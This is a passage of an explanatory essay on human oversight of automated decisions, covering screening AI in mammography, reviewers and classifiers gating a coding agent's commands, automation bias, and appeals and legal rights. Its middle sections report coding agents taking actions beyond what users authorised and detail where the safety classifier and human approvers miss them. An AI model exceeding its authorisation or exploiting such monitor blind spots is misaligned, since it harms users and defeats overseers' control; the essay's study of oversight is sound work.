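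Transfer to another clinic can also fail because of the threshold. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AI ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the threshold was wrong for the new images.

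After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could see the excess recalls quickly, but a rise in missed cancers would have been much harder to spot, because screening detected cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women.

Software updates can cause the same problem. On Norwegian mammograms, a newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. With the newer version, "two readers for a score of 10" is not quite the rule that the trial tested, even if the change looks like an improvement. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule most of the women with these cancers would have had only one reader.

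Some evidence suggests that the benefits hold across different equipment and groups of women. PRAIM included mammography machines from five manufacturers, and cancer detection rose by similar amounts in women with dense and less dense breasts (19% and 17%). The estimated rise was smaller for women in their fifties (12%) than for those in their sixties (23%). Kelly and colleagues found no notable disparities between ethnic groups, but the smaller groups had too few cancers to rule disparities out. The work saved by removing a second reading won't carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

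### What would an AI agent need?

Screening has several advantages that made these results possible. Readers look at a standard set of images and decide only whether the woman should come back for tests. The shop's refund agent has a fairly similar job, but a general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rewrite a database, and doing one well is little evidence that it will do the other well. *Augmentation or erosion?* found that AI helped doctors with narrow detection tasks, but in its only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, access to GPT-4 didn't improve doctors' scores (76% with it, 74% without). The model alone scored 92%. This is a single trial of an old model, but evidently a good doctor working with a good model doesn't always do better than either would alone.

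Screening programmes also know roughly how common cancer is, so PRAIM's developers could choose thresholds that would label about 60% of mammograms normal and trigger alerts on about 1.5%, and could predict the workload. A company can estimate such rates for refunds by auditing a random sample. One audit isn't enough for a general-purpose agent, because the rate of harmful actions changes with the task. Fraudsters, unlike tumours, also learn where the threshold is.

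Researchers usually find out about screening errors, because a missed cancer may cause symptoms or show up in the next screening round. Some AI agents' errors, such as a program that crashes, show up much faster, but a wrong figure in a business report may never be noticed. Waiting for outcomes is also slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time most AI companies would have replaced their models several times.

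Finally, screening already had trained second readers, and a reading takes about a minute. Checking an agent's forty-step task can take hours and may require a specialist, so a company can't assume that its reviewer will be as useful as a second radiologist. Radiologists who disagree can also get better evidence by recalling the woman for an ultrasound or a biopsy. The shop can similarly ask for another photograph, but an agent's reviewer often has to decide with the evidence she already has.

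The shop could still borrow MASAI's design. It could take claims that score just above the payment threshold, randomly send half of them to a reviewer, and let the agent pay the rest. Two months later, an auditor who doesn't know which claims had a reviewer could check a sample from each group. The manager would then know how many errors her reviewers prevent on those claims, instead of inferring it from a confidence score.

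## Do reviewers catch the errors put before them?

Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

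Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People also did worse as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

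| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A company that let either the check or the testers block a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. It would have paid people to review every command and raised the share it stopped by about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that got past the check. That is even lower than their usual rate, so the commands that were hard for the check were probably hard for people too.

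### How the automated check works

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't ask the user about each action. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead. Riskier ones, such as running a command or contacting a website, first go to a classifier, itself a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

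The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

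In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

If the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended. A user who gets these prompts has seen few others that day, and they are more likely than usual to matter, so she may well read them more carefully than the testers did. The experiment didn't test this, because it covered only sessions in which people approved everything by hand.

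Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want this result, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more work. The experiment also probably understated how well people review commands in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had no files to lose, which gave them less reason to read the prompt, and they may not have known what a normal command would look like.

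Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers, or the check, stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. This matters because a tester who rejected every command would have caught the dangerous one. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

None of this seems likely to close the gap. Even if people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only 54% of them.

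Data from real use point the same way, but less clearly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts about single actions. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99% of the actions are harmless, a careful user should approve about 99% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. But 39% isn't a detection rate, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

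Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons, the percentages could differ even if both modes were equally safe.

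### When it isn't clear what the user allowed

The same kind of check did far worse in an independent test, AmPermBench. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests of the sort a company's systems administrator might make, and used fixed rules to determine what each one authorised. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel her old job for a particular ticket on a shared cluster, where jobs with similar names belong to other people.

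The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%). Some kinds of action skip the classifier by design, but it still missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did examine.

| Test | What was wrong with the actions | Missed by the classifier | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's past cases | Claude had gone further than an employee wanted | 17% | 0.4%, on a separate set of ordinary actions |
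| Anthropic's experiment with testers | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% | Not given |
| AmPermBench | The action affected something the user hadn't authorised | 70% | 32% |

These figures are compatible. In the experiment with testers, anyone who understood the command could see that it was dangerous. In AmPermBench, a command that cancels one job looks the same whoever owns the job, and the classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, which might have shown the owner. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%. In their benchmark, more than half of the attempted changes were unauthorised, which would be very unusual in normal work.

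The test has other limits. It ran each request once, with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results date from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the projects it protects.

AmPermBench still shows a weakness in auto mode. When requests concerned higher-stakes systems, auto mode missed 75% of unauthorised actions, down from 88%, but blocked 35% of authorised ones, up from 9%. It became more cautious but not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Across all requests, the agent completed 32.8% safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no check.

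Ji and colleagues didn't test their cases on people. A stranger would probably find them as hard as the classifier did, but the user knows which jobs are hers and might catch most of the mistakes if the prompt named the job and its owner. Neither study tested users judging ambiguous actions in their own work, where human approval ought to be most useful.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is one of several explanations psychologists have for failures like the testers'. It can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An approval prompt makes the first mistake more likely, because the agent has in effect recommended the command by proposing it.

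Vigilance also declines. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on close monitoring applies to people watching something that hardly ever changes, and a long series of harmless prompts fits that description. People may also choose to put in less effort. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less incentive to try hard as an AI gets more accurate, so the results of working with it can get worse as the AI improves.

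People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there. This is a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with weapons in luggage or commands that delete a database.

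Because of this effect, reviewers contribute less as the agent improves. Suppose the shop's agent gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and a reviewer catches 80 of them, leaving 20 errors. If a better agent gets 10 wrong and the reviewer now catches only half, 5 errors remain. The customers are better off, but the reviewer catches 5 errors instead of 80 for the same wages.

Triage also changes prevalence. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if an AI sorts mammograms by risk, a radiologist may get a list with an unusually high share of cancers and may unknowingly shift her standard for calling something suspicious. A hospital that measured her accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases would therefore not know how accurate she is on the sorted list.

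### Radiologists with bad advice

Reviewing dangerous commands is a fairly new task, but radiologists train for years to spot rare abnormalities. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

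| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The wrong suggestions may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with reading without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. A rating one step off on the scale also isn't necessarily a missed cancer. On the other hand, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists who saw errors less often might have caught a smaller share of them.

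Other experiments suggest that the effect is real, though they are small or simulated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when an AI had wrongly cleared the mammogram. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers, so they were gathering less evidence of their own as well as deferring to the AI.

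Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain harmless scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when an AI had falsely marked something. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially given Dratsch's result.

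### Overseers with discriminatory advice

An overseer can also fail by rejecting advice for the wrong reasons. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants for a loan or a job in twelve pairs. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

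The participants followed the two AIs about equally often, but not very often. Even when an AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The advice still changed who they chose. Without AI, the participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI didn't remove their nationality bias.

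Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The overseers overrode good and bad advice alike, partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did little to prevent discrimination. An organisation that counted only how often people overrode the AI might have judged this oversight effective.

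The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most of them would have earned more by following either AI. It therefore can't show what people would do if their main job were to prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that an employer's instructions would matter a great deal.

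A University of Washington experiment found that people's hiring choices followed an AI's racial bias much more closely, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates in that experiment had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the AI's recommendations to guide them. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave people reasons, good or bad, to disagree with the AI.

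### When people resist bad advice

Call screeners at a US child-welfare agency did much better. They use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were more likely to send a social worker when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. The screeners seem to have been right, because among families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of those they visited.

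The screeners had information that didn't come from the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the agency's records, which were correct even when the software had miscalculated from them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) stresses that they were also free to act on what they found. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had only the image, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment had only the text of a command in someone else's project.

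The evidence is limited because it depends on what social workers decided after a visit, and nobody visited the families that the screeners ruled out. But these were real decisions about children, so they are better evidence of how people behave at work than a simulated mammogram is.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to fall short of the better one when the task was making a decision, and did better when the task was creating something, such as a piece of writing. The most useful finding for the shop is that the combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was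 better.

Most of the experiments predate current AI systems, and few divided the work in advance so that each side did what it was good at. How a company combines the two judgements also matters. In Anthropic's experiment, letting either the tester or the check block a command would have stopped 943 commands, while letting testers overrule the check would have stopped only the 143 they rejected.

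### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Planting test cases among the real ones is one of the best-supported ways to help reviewers catch rare errors. Airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Planted cases make targets less rare and provide the feedback that real work usually lacks. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Several other attempts to stop people from missing rare targets had failed.

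That was a visual search in a laboratory, and reviewing refunds is a different job. A shop that plants test cases should copy them from real mistakes, including ambiguous ones, because obvious fakes would train reviewers to look for obvious fakes. It should also make sure that approving a planted case never pays out money, and watch for false alarms, since reviewers who expect traps may start refusing honest customers.

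Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has moderately good support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people liked them less. The German screening programme's "safety net" works in this order too, though the PRAIM study didn't compare it with showing the alert at the start. The method loses much of the time the AI was meant to save, so the shop might use it only for a sample of claims or for the most expensive ones. The reviewer must also be able to form an opinion without the AI, which is harder if her skills have faded.

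Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions is promising, but the evidence for it is indirect. People reject plans far more often than single actions, and detection fell as prompts accumulated. However, Anthropic's study didn't test whether users would find a dangerous step planted in a plan. A bad step could be easier to miss in a long, otherwise sensible plan than in its own prompt, and an agent may later depart from the approved plan. Ji and colleagues make a narrower suggestion, that systems ask users to confirm risky actions they may have authorised instead of blocking those actions. For example, the user can quickly confirm whether job 4819 is hers, which the classifier has no way to determine.

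Rotating reviewers can prevent only the misses caused by fatigue. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh and 13.6% overall, so replacing everyone before they got tired would have raised the overall rate by only three or four percentage points. Rotation may help more when reviewers work eight-hour shifts, but only if they are good at the task while fresh.

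Training reviewers and urging them to take care seem less effective. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Dratsch, according to the Radiological Society of North America, has suggested showing the probability of each AI output and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested neither measure.

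The shop has to measure each reviewer's detection rate to find out whether any change it tries has worked. Overall accuracy is not a substitute, because a reviewer who approves everything scores well when invalid claims are rare. Planted cases measure the detection rate directly, but the shop needs a fair number of them. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, while catching 70 out of 100 narrows the range to about 60% to 78%. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had said they lacked.

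The manager can then work out whether a review is worth paying for. If the agent is 93% sure that a $200 claim is valid, paying it without review loses $14 on average. To recover the $5 cost of a review, the reviewer must catch at least 36% of the invalid claims, and more if she also refuses some valid ones. A reviewer who catches 90% saves $12.60 on average, but one who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, saves only $1.90, so the shop would lose less money by letting the agent pay without review.

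## When does an appeal to a person correct mistakes?

An appeal lets the person affected by a decision use what she knows to challenge it. A customer whose valid claim the shop refused has only that claim to think about and will probably notice the mistake at once, whereas a reviewer with hundreds of files has little reason to suspect any one of them. The agent or a member of staff escalates a case when something about it looks doubtful, usually before the decision takes effect. The customer can appeal to ask for another decision, usually afterwards, even if everybody at the shop is sure of the first one.

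### Facts that aren't in the file

Suppose a customer says that her $200 lamp never came, but the courier's record shows a signature. The agent is 99% sure that her claim is invalid, so it rejects it. She appeals and explains that she lives at number 14, but the courier took the lamp to number 41, where a stranger signed for it.

The agent's confidence score may have been well calibrated. If 99 of every 100 claims like hers are invalid, 99% was the right score, even though her claim was valid. No threshold would have separated her claim from the others, because the file didn't contain the fact that made it different. A second reviewer with the same file would probably have refused her too. In the London mammogram study, adjudicators who had only the images overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. An appeal can do better than such a review because it can bring in new evidence.

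Some appeals contain no new facts. A customer may point out that the agent misread her receipt, or argue that the policy is unfair to people in her position.

Appeals, like complaints, reveal almost nothing about claims that the shop wrongly paid. People harmed by a decision may also not know about it. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge, for example, could have appealed against OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

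### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

Suppose the shop refuses 1,000 claims in a month, 100 of those customers appeal, and the senior reviewer overturns 80 of the refusals. The shop's critics might say that 80% of its refusals are wrong, while its manager might say only 8% are.

Neither figure follows, even if the senior reviewer was right every time. She found 80 wrong refusals and 20 right ones, but nobody looked again at the other 900. If those were all right, 80 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, or 8%. If they were all wrong, the total is 980, or 98%. More generally, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and a share *s* of the appeals succeed, the share of wrong decisions is somewhere between

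*as* and 1 − *a*(1 − *s*)

The gap between these limits is 1 − *a*, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. The success rate shifts the range but doesn't narrow it.

People who don't appeal may still think the decision was wrong. A customer may be certain that the shop owes her $20 but not want to spend an hour proving it. Others don't know that they can appeal, can't write the shop's language well, or are too ill to try.

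The same problem affects figures on Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before they cover a treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

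| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

The last column is calculated from the formula and assumes that every appeal ruling is correct. Even the lower limits are debatable. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked paperwork that the doctor sent later. In those cases, the insurer may have decided reasonably on the information it had, but the patient still waited for treatment she should have received.

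Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped, but it stayed above 80% throughout. This suggests that many patients who didn't appeal could have won, but the evidence is weak because the insurers' rules and the mix of patients also changed.

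A random sample would be much better. Suppose the shop reopens 200 of the 900 refusals that nobody appealed and finds that 30 were wrong. That suggests about 135 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the successful appeals brings the estimate to 215 of the 1,000 refusals, or 21.5%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between about 17% and 27%. But the auditor has to contact the customers, because if she only rereads the files, she will agree with the agent about the lamp at number 41.

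### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge a platform's decision about a post or an account. They can complain to the platform, which mustn't leave the answer entirely to software. They can also go to a certified outside body, whose rulings the platform doesn't have to follow.

Users have challenged 165 million decisions through the first route, the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own reports, puts the share at 39% for the second half of 2025. The share ranged from about 10% at YouTube to 46% at TikTok and 94% at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

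Reversal rates are a poor way to rank platforms. A high rate can result from careless first decisions or from generous reviewers. YouTube's low rate may mean that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok or that it is worse at admitting them. By Maynard's count, YouTube also recorded about 1.5 million suspensions of users for plainly unfounded complaints. Some penalty for spam is reasonable, but a harsh one could deter people with good cases.

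Outside bodies seem to find against platforms far more often than the platforms' own reviewers do, but the largest figures appear to have a more mundane explanation than bias at the platforms. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

| Who decided | Decisions | In the user's favour |
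|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves, July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies, July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it had reviewed the content | 2,907 | 59% |

In 72% of its decisions, the centre never saw the content because the platform didn't send it. After 30 days without the content, the centre may rule for the user by default. A figure like 85% may therefore mostly reflect platforms not taking part. The 59% is more informative, but it still covers only people persistent enough to reach an outside body.

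Users get little from a default ruling, because the platform can ignore it. Appeals Centre Europe had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms had sent it what it needed for a decision in fewer than 150. The other users could at best win by default. Even rulings on the merits often change nothing. After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Its decisions also take 65 days on average, by which time most people have stopped looking at the post.

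The centre avoids one common weakness of appeals, because people can also challenge a decision to leave a post up. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of those disputes, compared with 52% of disputes about removed posts. Campaign groups choose which posts to report, so these figures don't show which kind of mistake is more common on the platforms, but they do show that platforms make both kinds. If only people whose posts were removed could appeal, the centre would not find the mistakes in leaving posts up.

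### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board takes far fewer cases and has more power over each. Its decisions on cases bind Meta, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board also publishes short decisions on cases in which Meta reversed itself after the Board had selected the case. Meta could have corrected these mistakes on its own but did so only once it knew the Board was going to review them.

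The Oversight Board can't hear every appeal, so it looks for cases that affect many users or raise important questions about Meta's rules. It then recommends changes to those rules, though Meta can refuse to make them. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says 74% have been carried out, are in progress, or cover work that Meta says it already does. Including work Meta already does makes the Board's influence look larger than it is. But a single accepted recommendation can change the outcome for millions of people who never appealed.

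In 2026 the Board took up account bans, starting with an Instagram user who had 70,000 followers and had threatened a journalist. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the Board agreed with the ban but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts. More than 750 people sent comments. Many said that they couldn't appeal, that they never got an explanation, or that their appeals seemed to have been rejected without a person reading them. People who comment on such a case aren't a random sample of users, but the Board took the complaints seriously. It suggested that Meta let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal and tell them when it has used AI to help penalise them.

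In December the Board announced another case about a ban. The account had a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders, a racial slur in its name and no posts. Its owner hadn't appealed, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta itself escalated the case to the Board because it found such accounts hard to judge. A body that heard only appeals would never have considered the case, though the rule for profile pictures affects many other people.

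### Account bans at AI companies

AI companies also ban people, and a ban can harm somebody who uses a chatbot for work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. Since only 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, the share of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 0.4% to 97%.

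The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban, and a spammer who loses fifty accounts is unlikely to write fifty appeals. But the totals don't separate spammers from ordinary customers, who may face a much higher rate of mistakes.

In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and granted about 4% of them, overturning 1,500 bans (*Platform Security*, 2025). So bans rose about tenfold in eighteen months, while successful appeals rose 28-fold. Most of the rise in bans came after the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts. Anthropic may well have made more mistakes when it suddenly banned eight times as many accounts. Or its reviewers may have become more generous, or more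 people with good cases may have found the appeal form. Publishing the reasons for the reversals would help show which of these happened.

At five minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours to review, or roughly 35 people working full-time for six months. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a large AI company to leave appeals entirely to software, though complicated cases would need more than five minutes.

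The companies promise rather little to people who appeal. Anthropic says it will reply "as soon as we can". OpenAI says in *Transparency and content moderation* that it "may" notify a user of the details and reasons when it acts against her, and "may reassess" if she appeals. If her appeal succeeds, it will reverse the decision.

### The legal right to a person

European law goes further for important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a mortgage would normally count, while refusing to refund a lamp probably wouldn't. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on the contract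 or on the person's agreement must still let them bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" matters because, if a bank's computer rejects a loan and a clerk clicks "confirm", the bank could claim that a human made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. A bank had rejected a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. According to the German court that referred the case,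 a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judgment doesn't settle whether the ruling applies when a lender follows the score in, say, 80% of cases.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that this was real human involvement. Two years later the court of appeal disagreed, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff had done much more than a symbolic check. Together, the SCHUFA and Uber rulings make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who changes nothing.

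California passed a narrower law on 30 September 2026. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies from July 2027 and forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system to fire or discipline somebody. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that if an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so California's courts will probably have to answer the question that SCHUFA left open.

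National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of a mistake the check could catch. A system reads an employee's timecards and reports that she is often absent. A person opens her file and finds that she is on protected leave. The system counted the days correctly but had no information about why she was away.

The law gives an employee less protection after the decision is made. Her employer must tell her that it relied mainly on a system and that a person corroborated the result, and must name someone she can contact for more information. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. But the person who explains a dismissal doesn't necessarily have to reconsider it.

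Lawmakers also weakened the bill as they amended it. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue for damages and left enforcement to public officials, with a penalty of $500 per violation. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted references to "deactivation", the word Uber and similar companies use for shutting a driver's account. The law would therefore probably not help drivers who work as independent contractors, even though drivers like them brought the leading European case.

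### Building an appeal that works

The customer with the missing lamp needs several things before an appeal can help her. First, the shop has to tell her that it has refused her claim and how to challenge the refusal. Michigan's benefit-fraud system failed at this step because its questionnaires went unread.

She also needs to know why the shop rejected her claim. If the shop tells her that somebody signed for the lamp at 3:10 p.m. on Tuesday, she can reply that she was at work, but if it says only that her claim "doesn't meet our policy", she won't know that the problem is a signature. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

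The form must then let her add an explanation or evidence. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram didn't seem to let users do this when they appealed. Fines for such failings can reach 6% of a company's global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). An appeal without new evidence can still catch a careless mistake, but it can't catch this one, because the reviewer would need that evidence to see it.

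Someone who didn't make the first decision should read the customer's reply, preferably before seeing the agent's reasons, to limit automation bias. The reviewer's bonus shouldn't depend on keeping refunds low.

If she decides the customer is right, the shop has to pay and undo whatever else followed from the refusal. When Appeals Centre Europe overturned TikTok's suspension of a Romanian user, it recommended that TikTok restore his post and also remove the "strike" from his record, which could otherwise have counted towards another suspension.

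Appeals should also have a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. A patient who wins her appeal after three months may have been in pain the whole time. The shop could promise to answer within ten days and to pay the claim if it doesn't, at least for small amounts.

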